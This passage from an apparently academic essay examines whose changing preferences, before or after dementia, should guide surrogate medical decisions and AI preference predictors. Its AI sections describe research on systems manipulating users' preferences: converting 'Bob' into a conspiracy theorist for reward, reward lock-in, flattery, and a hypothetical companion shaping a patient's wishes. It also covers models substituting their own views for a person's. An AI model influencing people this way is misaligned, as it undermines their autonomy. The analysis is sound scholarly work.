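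*The problem of value change* objects that how a value changed is irrelevant. On this view, if a person with dementia can still value things, others should respect what she values now. The objection works well against a literal reading of "choosing", because healthy people fall in love, tire of their careers and lose their faith over many years without deciding to. A rule that discounted unchosen changes would discount almost everyone's current values.

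In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) offers a test that doesn't require the person to have chosen to give up the value. His Revision Model holds that a person's former value still bears on her interests, as far as it remains relevant to her life, unless she is answerable for no longer holding it. She is answerable if she can still understand and appreciate why she held it and can reflect critically on it, because it then makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. Someone who let an ideal fade while she was busy with other things is answerable, since she could have reconsidered it at any time. So is a woman who has forgotten her whole past but reasons as well as ever, because somebody can tell her what she used to care about and she can assess it afresh. But a man who still has the concept of privacy and can no longer feel any of his old concern for it may not be answerable.

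The model also explains why people normally ignore one another's past values. Franklin-Hall treats a value as a judgement about what is good for one's life, and people can correct their judgements. Taking someone's judgement seriously means letting her later verdict replace her earlier one. When dementia removes her ability to consider the question, she reaches no later verdict. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who wrote that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The usual reason for ignoring her earlier verdict therefore no longer applies.

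Unlike Jaworska, Franklin-Hall applies the test to each value separately. She holds that a person's present outlook takes priority for as long as the person can value anything or, in her later work, care about anything. He considers Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and takes joy in giving the family heirlooms to neighbours, though keeping them in the family once mattered a great deal to her. Suppose that at 85 she still cares about other things, but at 88 she no longer cares about anything. On Jaworska's view, keeping the heirlooms would not be part of her good at 85 but would become part of it again at 88. Franklin-Hall finds it more plausible that the old value matters throughout her decline or not at all. The same reasoning answers *The problem of value change*. Ruth's affection for her visitors shows that she can still value people, not that she has reconsidered her view about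 the life of the mind.

An old value that survives the test is only one of the person's interests, alongside her present concerns. It loses its force if she held it only for the enjoyment it gave her, or if it rested on a wrong prediction about life with dementia. For cases where old and new conflict, Franklin-Hall proposes a thought experiment in which the woman, as she was just before her impairment, watches her later self and sympathises with what that self cares about. The question is what she would want if she knew she was about to take that later self's place. Nobody knows what Ruth would answer, and Franklin-Hall deliberately uses everyday cases because he thinks life-and-death ones distort the analysis. So even if Ruth has lost her old value without ever revising it, his model doesn't establish that her doctor should withhold the antibiotics.

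Some philosophers deny that a lost value can matter. Jennifer Hawkins holds that nothing can directly benefit a person at a given time unless she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it. Franklin-Hall answers with the example of a dying man who longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She forgives him in a voicemail, but by then he is so ill that the message only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. It seems wrong to say that the forgiveness did him no good, and Franklin-Hall concludes that a person's settled outlook matters more than his state at the time. He thinks this conclusion extends easily to dementia, but the cases seem quite different, because the dying man still has his longing and would feel it again if he felt better, while Ruth may no longer have the value she once held.

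### Transformation

Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, gives a different account of why wishes change. She starts with a real patient, Mrs Black, who before her illness had not wanted treatment to prolong her life if she could no longer recognise her friends and family. At 85, Mrs Black was diagnosed with mid-stage dementia. She could not recall her relatives' names or faces, but her nurses found her exceptionally happy. She then developed a serious bacterial infection.

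Walsh argues that dementia is a transformative experience, a concept from the philosopher L. A. Paul. A person can't properly imagine such an experience until she has it, and it changes some of the central things she cares about. Having a first child and fighting in a war are standard examples. Walsh concludes that preferences changed in this way are legitimate and deserve moral weight in medical decisions. If she is right, Jongsma's picture of pure loss is incomplete. Ruth at 78 knows what it is like to live with dementia, which she could not have known at 70. Her wish for treatment may draw on that knowledge even if she can't put it into words.

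In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul supports Walsh and adds that no higher-order preference resolves the conflict. Mrs Black would have refused treatment before the change and wants it now, and there is no further fact about what she prefers overall. Paul warns families that a directive may no longer suit the person who now exists. But if the two sets of preferences have no common measure, that is no more a reason to follow the later set than the earlier one. Walsh needs a further argument for following the later set, such as Dresser's point that it is the later patient who has to live or die with the decision.

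Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, notes that one can give present preferences some weight and still give earlier directives more. He adds that Walsh's patients mostly have early or mid-stage dementia and can still say what they want, whereas Dworkin was writing about severe dementia. Persad also argues that, on Paul's own theory, a person who doesn't value discovering a new way of living has good reason to avoid it. He doubts that life with dementia is as unimaginable as Walsh suggests, because some dementias are reversible and people who have recovered could report what it was like. Such reports would help someone like Ruth at 70 decide, though a patient who recovers has had a different illness from one who declines until she dies.

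Walsh and Franklin-Hall disagree partly about evidence. Franklin-Hall agrees that a delegate must consider how living with dementia might have changed the person's mind, so he has the woman in his thought experiment observe her later self. But he rejects Walsh's suggestion that nobody can reasonably infer what caused the change. If a devoted grandmother stops recognising her grandchildren and no longer asks after them, her family won't suppose that experience has taught her to care less about them. It is much harder to infer what caused Ruth's wish to live, since either damage or experience could easily have produced it.

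### Authenticity

In *Still There*, Carter recalls that when she worked as a carer, relatives often said things like "That's not him really", and that their certainty struck her. Her *Advance Directives* argues that a preference is authentic if the person isn't alienated from it, and that Margo, who has dementia, authentically prefers to live. Margo can't survey her own preferences, so a surrogate has to do it for her, and the result depends on which Margo the surrogate imagines. Carter argues that the surrogate should imagine Margo as she is now, with dementia, but able to reflect on the directive and on her present wishes. She rejects imagining the healthy woman who signed the directive, because that woman had no idea what living with dementia would be like. Carter thinks Margo as she is now, if she could reflect, would find the directive alien.

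One objection is that if Margo could reflect, she might start to care again about the shape of her whole life. Carter grants that this is conceivable but sets it aside because Margo will never recover from dementia and nothing in her behaviour suggests such a concern. The imagined reflection therefore leaves out the concerns that reflection might revive, so the imagined Margo is bound to approve of what the real one already wants. Franklin-Hall's thought experiment is biased the other way, as he partly admits, because it asks how the earlier woman's outlook would change. He defends it by arguing that only someone without the impairment can consider both perspectives.

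Carter thinks a patient's old values can still count after dementia begins. In her example, a patient has refused a treatment because it would probably leave her doubly incontinent, which she regards as an intolerable indignity. Her surrogate should assume that she still thinks so unless something suggests otherwise, such as her having had episodes of incontinence without seeming to mind. Jongsma would say that not minding is what one would expect if the patient had lost the value. Carter can reply that, since the dementia is permanent, the patient as she is now is the only person whose feelings about incontinence the surrogate could be protecting.

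### Hard cases

When Ruth adopts a religion at 74 with her mind intact, all these accounts let her new values govern, but for different reasons. Franklin-Hall would say that she can explain what she used to believe and why she no longer does, even if the faith simply came over her at a funeral. Walsh's reasoning distinguishes less between cases, because Paul counts religious conversion and dementia as the same sort of experience, so the idea of transformation does not help a delegate tell them apart.

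The case is harder if Ruth later loses her faith to dementia. Jaworska describes a Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had found it unacceptable to withhold lifesaving treatment for any reason. As Alzheimer's disease undermined his reasoning, most of his beliefs faded. Now, grieving for his wife, he says he is ready to die. Suppose Ruth's new religion also required her to preserve life, but she forgets her faith and turns down the antibiotics at 78. Her wish would then agree fully with a model trained on her life up to 70. But on the Revision Model, the value with the best claim to endure is the faith of her mid-seventies, which appears in neither the model's data nor her present wishes.

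New pleasures are easier to judge. Suppose Ruth always thought sentimental songs were rubbish and now sings along to them on the radio. The disease may well have caused the change, by removing her taste or merely her embarrassment, but that is no reason to turn off songs she enjoys. Her old contempt probably only reflected her taste in music, so it lapsed when her taste changed. The case would be different if she had thought it undignified for a judge to sing in front of strangers. Franklin-Hall would then count both the dignity and the pleasure, and a carer could respect both by playing the songs in Ruth's own room. Ms Bell's pleasure in giving is riskier to indulge, because the heirlooms would be hard to get back. Her daughter could put away the few pieces that mattered most and leave her plenty of others to give.

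Suppose a man refused for thirty years to speak to his son because the son had married a man. Dementia erases both the quarrel and the conviction behind it, and he greets the couple with delight. Hardly anyone would want to restore the conviction. But he lost it rather than revised it, and if he can no longer understand it, he isn't answerable for dropping it, so the central clause of the Revision Model implies that the old value endures. Carter's own example of a welcome change, white supremacists who give up their views when they see contrary data, doesn't address this case, because those people revised their beliefs. Her test does avoid the unwelcome result, since the father isn't alienated from his new warmth. But it gives the same answer about the grandmother who has forgotten her grandchildren and is perfectly content, and that is much harder to accept.

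If all that matters is how a value disappeared, the prejudice and the grandmother's love must be treated alike. Franklin-Hall distinguishes them by also requiring that the value was worth something in the first place. He imagines Friedrich, who despised the elderly and thought his own concerns should be disregarded once he was old, and says others might discount that judgement or set it aside entirely. This seems right, but it lets the delegate judge the principal's values as well as interpret them. Ruth's remark that life without argument isn't worth prolonging is fairly close to Friedrich's opinion. Whether a doctor set it aside on the same ground could depend on whether they admired it or thought it insulted people with dementia.

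The most difficult changes happen in early decline. Suppose that at 76, with mild dementia, Ruth tells her daughter one morning that she used to be a terrible snob about cleverness and no longer minds the thought of losing hers. By evening she can't explain what she meant. Franklin-Hall concedes that the ability to appreciate an old value comes in degrees and that hard cases may call for caution, but he gives no threshold. He insists that neither a diagnosis nor visible impairment shows that someone has stopped being answerable.

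His account has an implication for such mornings that he doesn't state. If Ruth understood her old view well enough when she rejected it, she changed her mind, and later forgetting her reasons doesn't restore the old view. Her remark that morning would then be her last considered judgement on the question, and it would support treatment at 78. A delegate would need a record of what she said and how well she understood it. A remark made on one good morning might still be too little to outweigh a conviction of fifty years, particularly if her daughter had prompted it. It would count for more if she said similar things over several weeks and could describe what she was giving up.

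### What a personal model can show

A personal model can detect when a person's request conflicts with what they said before. It might show that Ruth's request at 78 conflicts with what she said at 70, and that the conflict comes from her view about following arguments rather than a fear of hospitals. That would keep a delegate from confusing a changed value with changed circumstances, since a person can want different things at different ages for the same underlying reasons.

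Even a large difference between what Ruth says at 78 and what the model predicts can't show whether she revised the value or lost it. That depends on how she could respond if somebody asked her about her former view, and the model's data, which stop when she was 70, contain nothing about that. Retraining the model on what she says now would remove the difference without explaining how it arose.

However, the model's record can help someone ask about an old value. Franklin-Hall thinks that, in all but the most severe cases, we can't reasonably infer that an old value endures without having talked with the person about her past perspective. Ruth's daughter may know that her mother prized her intellect, but not why. The interviews contain Ruth's reasons in her own words, and her daughter could read her a short passage on a good morning and ask what she makes of it. If Ruth says she was proud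 in those days and has since found other things to live for, she is probably revising her view as she speaks. If she can't see why anybody would mind losing an argument, she has probably lost the value.

Many answers will be less clear. When Ms Bell's daughter reminds her what the heirlooms used to mean, Ms Bell makes a joke and changes the subject. She may not understand, or she may be tactfully ending the conversation. People with dementia may also agree with whatever someone reads to them, especially if it comes in a confident version of their own voice. It would be safer to use Ruth's actual words than new sentences from the model. It would also be safer to ask the question neutrally and repeat it on other days. Even if there were a clear sign that she had lost the value, her doctor would still have to weigh it against her wish to get better.

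## Which of a person's changing preferences a model should serve

Illness, experience and reflection can all change what a person wants. So can an AI that acts for her, through what it shows, recommends or says to her. If its designers only instruct it to satisfy her preferences, they haven't specified whether it should serve the ones she had when she started using it or the ones she has after years of using it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a mathematical framework for this problem.

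### Scoring by a person who changes

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the AI takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function $R$ scores the move. The AI's designers look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total score. When the task is to serve a person, the reward function represents her preferences and stays fixed.

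Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges events. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so an event that scores well by her standards today can score badly by next year's. The AI's actions can influence how $\theta$ changes. The highest total reward is therefore undefined until someone specifies which $\theta$'s reward function to use.

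One option is to score each step by the person as she is at that step. This is the real-time objective, where $H$ is the number of steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Another is to score every step by the person as she was at the start, which is the initial-reward objective:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript on $\theta$, but they can lead to opposite actions. In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the AI stops showing them, he goes back to his natural state.

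Under the real-time objective, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and ten steps earn 800. With the paper's numbers, the best policy is to convert Bob whenever the AI plans more than two steps ahead. Nobody told the AI to change him, but doing so raises the total because most of the steps are scored by the preferences he has after converting.

The initial-reward objective protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, since every conspiracy theory then loses the AI 100 points. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he stops believing them, because only his initial preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the AI on Bob's later preferences may not help, since by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

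A personal model frozen at its training date is close to the initial-reward objective, with the training date as step zero. One difference is that Ruth's model only makes predictions, which don't influence her until someone acts on them. A doctor who follows the model when she is 78 bases her care on the values she had at 70, but he doesn't try to restore those values in her. Full lock-in would require a model that does more than predict. If Ruth's model also managed her diary, and its designers scored it by her views at 70, it could improve its score when she was 74 by discarding invitations from her new church.

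An obvious objection to the Bob example is that −100 is too small. If Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have said −10,000, and converting him would no longer produce a higher total score over any ordinary stretch of time. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely. Adding their scores together also assumes that a point is worth the same to both of them, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

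A second example shows that the scores alone can't settle the matter. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once the nudging has made her feel energetic, she approves of it, even for times when she is tired. Her case is mathematically the same as Bob's, yet plenty of people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but be happy for it to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores can give both answers. Ruth's scores at 70 and 78 likewise wouldn't show whether she had revised her old view or lost it.

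### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two above, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person at each step | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | By the person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
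| Initial reward | By the person at the start | It can lock in old preferences, and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had at each step if the AI had done nothing | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person at each step, but the AI may not alter the natural course of her preferences | It often leaves the AI little to do |
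| Myopic reward | By the person now, for the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the AI can do less for her |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and serving those preferences can still drive her away from them |
| ParetoUD | It rules out any policy that some version of her ranks below inaction, then picks one that no other permitted policy improves on for every version | Often only inaction qualifies |

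They conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and they chose the numbers, so the results prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

The last entry is probably the most appealing for someone like Ruth, because it requires the AI never to leave any version of her worse off than if it had done nothing. Under this rule, whether Ruth gets the antibiotics depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means withholding them, then giving them breaks the rule, since Ruth at 70 would rank treatment below no treatment. Withholding them automatically satisfies the rule, however much Ruth at 78 objects. But if doing nothing means whatever the hospital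 would have done without a personal model, and the hospital gives antibiotics to patients who ask for them, the rule forbids withholding them. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice.

The natural shifts objective has a different problem with dementia. Bob's natural course is how his opinions would have developed without the AI's influence, but Ruth's includes the effects of her disease. Under this objective, the AI would protect Ruth's values from its own influence but accept whatever dementia did to them. Dworkin would think this gets the priorities badly wrong.

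Most of the philosophers' views fit the privileged objective. Dworkin would privilege the convictions Ruth had before her dementia, and Carter would privilege the preferences she would have now if she could reflect on them. Carroll and colleagues accept this objective as long as somebody has picked the right preferences. This doesn't settle the authority question, but having to pick the preferences makes a designer less likely to answer it by accident.

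One way to avoid this choice is to stop treating preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once her preferences change, and that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This works well in Bob's case, because hardly anyone thinks a good assistant would convert him in order to please him. It helps Ruth's doctor less, since people who disagree about the antibiotics also disagree about what a good surrogate would do.

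### The reluctant poet and the weighted selves

The initial-reward objective has a stranger defect than lock-in. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it and score every step of that life at −10.

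The initial-reward objective tells the AI to make Derek a poet and keep him at it. This objective ignores his later preferences but still gives the AI a reason to change them, because helping him pursue his ambition destroys it. The real-time objective, which served Bob so badly, leaves Derek alone, and the paper treats this as the desirable result. That judgement can be challenged, because Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. A reader who thinks his ambition should outweigh years of misery is close to Dworkin's view of Margo.

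In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person making a decision should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the best weighted total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth at 70 would score the antibiotics at −80 compared with no treatment, and that Ruth at 78 scores them at +50. If each self has half the weight, the total is −15, so she goes without them. If the earlier self has less than about 38% of the weight, the total is positive and she gets them.

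A follower of Dworkin would give nearly all the weight to Ruth at 70, and a follower of Dresser would give nearly all of it to Ruth at 78. Someone with a position in between might let Ruth's old conviction rule out a painful operation but not a course of tablets.

However, the method needs a weight for each self, and Ruth's family and doctors would be arguing about those weights. It also needs a way to count selves. If every year of Ruth's adult life counted equally, her competent years would outweigh her years with dementia on almost any question. The method also needs a score for how much each self wants something. A personal model can supply a figure for Ruth at 70 to two decimal places, but Ruth at 78 can only say that she wants her medicine, so somebody else has to estimate how much she wants it. Finally, Pettigrew is writing about a person who chooses for herself. If she misjudges the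 weights, the mistake is her own, which is not true when a delegate sets them for her.

### How much moral choices shift in two weeks

Ruth might also disagree with her model because of ordinary inconsistency, rather than dementia or a change of heart. People often answer the same question differently on different days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices.

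Volunteers decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, level of obesity, hours of work the patient could do afterwards, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the organ. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could do up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

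On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They changed their answers least often when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and most often when some facts favoured each patient. Participants who considered more of the facts also changed their answers more often.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate simple model to each person's answers from each session, and checked whether each person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). But people differed widely in how steady they were. In both their repeated answers and their fitted models, 147 participants were steadier than the median and 153 were less steady. When the researchers trained a neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage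 points higher for the less steady group.

They also trained a model on one session and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the unsteady group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the later the test session was. Training on the second session showed a similar trend that narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was smaller for everyone else. So a model starts to go out of date within days for some people, although for many it hardly does.

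The study can't say which of these changes deserve respect. The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it shouldn't. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone don't distinguish the two and that researchers also need people's reasons. Jongsma and Franklin-Hall reached much the same point about dementia from the other direction. (One of the researchers, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, discloses that he owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, though the results are hardly an advertisement for it.)

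Two weeks is much shorter than the eight years between Ruth's interviews and her pneumonia, and allocating a stranger's kidney is unlike deciding about one's own treatment. People may also be steadier about convictions they have held for decades. But the study suggests an easy improvement to any personal model. If Ruth's interviewers had put the same dilemmas to her several times over a few months, her delegate would have a measure of how much her answers varied when she was well. Her request for antibiotics at 78 would be a real departure if she had refused them in every version of the question at 70, but it would be little evidence of change if she had refused them four times out of five. In that second case, a confident prediction from the model would hide a doubt she already had at 70.

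### Copying choices or serving interests

Instead of choosing between a person's preferences at different times, a model might try to work out what is good for her in the long run, whatever she says at any time. Political theorists have argued about the same choice for elected representatives, who can vote as their constituents would or use their own judgement. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

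Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two approaches in four language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. In one condition, which we can call copying, each model predicted how each person would vote on a list of policies. The paper calls this the "delegate" condition, using the word more narrowly than to mean anyone who decides for someone else. In the trustee condition, the model estimated how well a yes and a no would each serve that person over time. Some prompts asked for a score out of 100 for each of six five-year periods, and others for one short-term and one long-term score. The researchers then combined the scores with different weights on the future and took the option with the higher total as the vote.

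They also asked each model whether the policy would benefit society, without reference to any voter, and treated the answer as the model's default view. On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustee votes that put most weight on the long term matched this default more often. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, and it also rose for both smaller models.

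Predicted votes changed most for the profiles that had initially agreed least with the default. Agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic ones. It rose from 54% to 76% for profiles with incomes under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those above $100,000.

The case for the trustee approach comes from five policies on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. The trustee votes generally moved towards the experts' position, except with GPT-4o mini. Among Republican profiles, support for that position rose from 68% to 87%. But Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the models' default view matched the experts' on all five policies. The same pull towards the default would produce both sets of results, so the experiment can't show that the models' reasoning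 improved the votes. Separating the two explanations would require a question on which the experts are right and a model's default view is wrong.

The voters were also imaginary, so nobody can check whether a trustee vote served their interests, or whether the copied votes matched what such people would do. Newer models have since replaced the four in the study and may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that asking a model to consider someone's long-term good can replace much of what is distinctive about her with the model's own opinions, and that people with unusual views have the most to lose.

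Ruth's views are unusual. If her doctor asked a trustee-style model what would serve her best, its default view about life with dementia would probably affect the answer, whatever that view was. The doctor might not notice, because the model would explain its answer using Ruth's biography. He could at least check for this as the researchers did, by asking the same question about a patient with no biography and comparing the two answers.

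### A model that talks with the person every day

All this assumes that nobody uses Ruth's model until her doctor needs it. But a company could also sell it as a companion. Suppose Ruth starts talking to hers every evening when she is 71, enjoys it, and continues as her dementia develops. By the time she is 78, some of the wishes that her doctor compares with the model's predictions may have come from the model.

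*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including being asked about them. People think better of a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though both figures carry the same information. After choosing between two things, people tend to like the chosen one more, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with. An evening conversation offers many chances for both effects, and someone who can't remember yesterday's explanation may be especially easily swayed by today's wording.

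How the companion influenced Ruth would depend on its objective. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them into approving therefore counts as a success. A companion trained this way might agree with whatever Ruth said. If she complained that her daughter never visited, it would sympathise, and after a month of this she might want to change her will. A companion designed to keep her true to herself would instead reinforce her old values. Each time she lost the thread of a conversation, it might remind her how much she had always prized a clear mind. At 78 she might then refuse the antibiotics in her own old phrases, which the companion had repeated to her the week before.

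That refusal adds little evidence if Ruth's words came from the model, though the doctor would find the agreement between patient and model very convincing. Retraining would make the problem worse, because a model updated on their evening talks would partly be learning from its own output. The companion could also have influenced her request for antibiotics, if it had spent the afternoon cheering her up with talk of next summer.

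A designer might try to prevent this by scoring the companion on one conversation at a time, so that it would gain nothing from changing Ruth slowly over the years. Carroll and colleagues find that such short horizons remove some incentives for influence, but not for influence that works immediately, such as a clickbait headline. Short horizons also leave out the long-term harm that might have counted against such influence. Scoring the companion this way would therefore still reward flattery.

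It would also be hard to tell how much the companion had changed Ruth. The framework measures influence against how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Researchers could estimate that for a large group by comparing users with non-users, but not for Ruth alone. Her delegate would have to rely on simpler precautions, such as keeping an untouched copy of the model from when she was 70, saving the conversations, and having a nurse ask about important wishes while the companion is switched off. The saved conversations could show who raised a subject first. If Ruth asked a nurse for medicine before the companion had mentioned her chest, the companion probably didn't give her the idea.

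Even a wish that started with the companion may be Ruth's own. People get ideas from friends, sermons and novels, and nobody thinks less of the ideas for that. If her conversion at 74 had begun with a religious text the companion read to her, she could still have thought it over and rejected it. One test Kanwal and Tran propose is whether the person endorses the change on reflection, and at 74 Ruth was able to do that. At 78 she may not be, and by then she may be spending more time with the companion than with anyone else.

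## How accurately models and relatives predict a person's choices

The model predicts that Ruth would have refused antibiotics, but her doctor doesn't yet know how much to trust that prediction. That depends on how the model was built and how accurate such models are when researchers can check their answers. He should also ask how accurately Ruth's daughter can predict her mother's choices, since he would otherwise rely on her.

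### How developers make a personal model

Developers first choose the data. Earp and colleagues would use medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and possibly browsing and purchase histories, in addition to the kinds of material used for Ruth's model. They would also let relatives answer questions about the patient after she loses capacity. They would leave out anything she had asked them to exclude, such as decade-old posts that no longer reflected her views.

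The developers also need a training date. This is often the date the data end, because the person stopped writing emails or nobody interviewed her again.

Developers can then adapt a general language model to the person in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on her text and changes some of its internal settings so that its output resembles hers. Developers can give some data more weight by repeating it more often during training, so Ruth's interviews about illness could count for more than her letters about the garden. The other way is to leave the model unchanged and include information about her in the prompt with every question. This makes updating easy, since a new fact takes only another line of text.

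*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* describes a prototype of the second kind, ACPAgent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its 15 users, aged 40 or over, listed the activities that made life meaningful to them and chose goals such as prolonging life or avoiding suffering. They also rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. The program combined this profile with a description of a medical situation and asked the model whether the person would want resuscitation. Each reply contained a line of thinking, a recommendation, reasons, and a yes or no.

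To ask Ruth's model about the pneumonia, someone would have to describe her dementia, the infection, and what would probably happen with and without antibiotics. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to give a yes or no and also estimate how certain the patient would have been, how strongly she would have felt, and how she would have wanted others to decide, for instance how much say her daughter should have. A language model generates the reasons for its prediction in the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not describe what produced the yes or no.

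### The demographic alternative

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an older design, the patient preference predictor (P3), which uses none of Ruth's own words. It starts with a large survey of the general population, in which people say which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and give details such as their age, gender and insurance status. Statisticians then work out how those details relate to the choices, to produce a formula that can estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from her details alone.

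Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A P3 might indicate that most young women of her background would refuse continued tube feeding, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that S would want it. Both tools could be working correctly, since S's wishes may differ from those of most women like her.

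A P3 can't distinguish Ruth from another 78-year-old retired judge who wants every available treatment. But the people in its survey answered questions about treatment, which most of Ruth's letters don't discuss. Developers could combine the designs by training a model on population surveys and then adapting it to the individual.

Marchegiani argues that a personal model is unnecessary if a patient left relevant evidence of her wishes, because people can consult it themselves, and that the model can't help if she left none. The first claim seems too quick. Ruth's letters and interviews might run to thousands of pages, and someone would have to interpret her remark about following an argument before drawing any conclusion from it about antibiotics. But the argument does suggest that a personal model has to predict choices better than both a demographic formula and a relative who has read the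 same pages.

### Data from the wrong part of a life

*Keeping the humans in the loop*, a 2025 commentary by Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, describes a hypothetical patient called Stephan, a middle-aged immigrant with diabetes. He arrives at hospital confused, with sepsis from a foot ulcer. His doctor is considering amputation and could consult a P4 built from his emails and online posts. Seventeen years ago, soon after his diagnosis, Stephan wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he stopped communicating online and turned to his support worker, Emily, who became his guide to advances in prosthetics and vision treatment. Two years ago the birth of his first grandchild gave him new purpose and joy.

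Stephan's posts contain strong evidence that he opposed amputation and nothing about the grandchild. The model's information about him is at least five years old, although he could presumably decide for himself until the sepsis. The views it reflects may be much older if he wrote most about his illness when he was angriest. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't give recent sentences more weight than old ones, so one angry year with many posts can influence the model more than ten calm years with few.

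Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, calls this the "frozen self" error, meaning that a system represents outdated values as current ones. Ahmad recommends recording the date of each statement and letting people update their values over time. The dates help only if the model uses them well, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had language models imitate real people who had answered surveys at different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date, or what was happening at the time, barely affected their accuracy, although they usually recognised the date. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever the researchers told it. The experiment varied the date of the survey, not the dates of a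 person's own statements, so it doesn't show that Ahmad's remedy would fail, but it suggests that developers should test it.

Even if the posts were dated, Stephan's doctor would have to ask Emily to learn about his grandchild. But if every prediction came with the date of the latest relevant statement behind it, an old date could at least alert the doctor that she should ask. This is feasible when the statements are in the prompt. Fine-tuning blends them into the model's weights, which makes it hard to trace an answer to a particular post.

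A later training date isn't always better, either. If Ruth's interviewers had carried on until she was 77, the data would include a year or more of conversations from after her dementia began. A model trained on all of it would mix her earlier views with views she expressed when she perhaps could no longer reflect on her values. The developers could avoid this by saving a separate copy of the model each year, but somebody would still have to decide which copy to use.

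### The base model's typical answers

A fine-tuned model keeps most of what the general model learned from other people's text, and it can rely on this where it has little data from Ruth. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how far a statement of someone's values moves a general model away from its usual answer. It used four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and two cases, one cancer and one heart, adapted from the notes of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Each model saw each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement of the patient's values, for example that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. Each time, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

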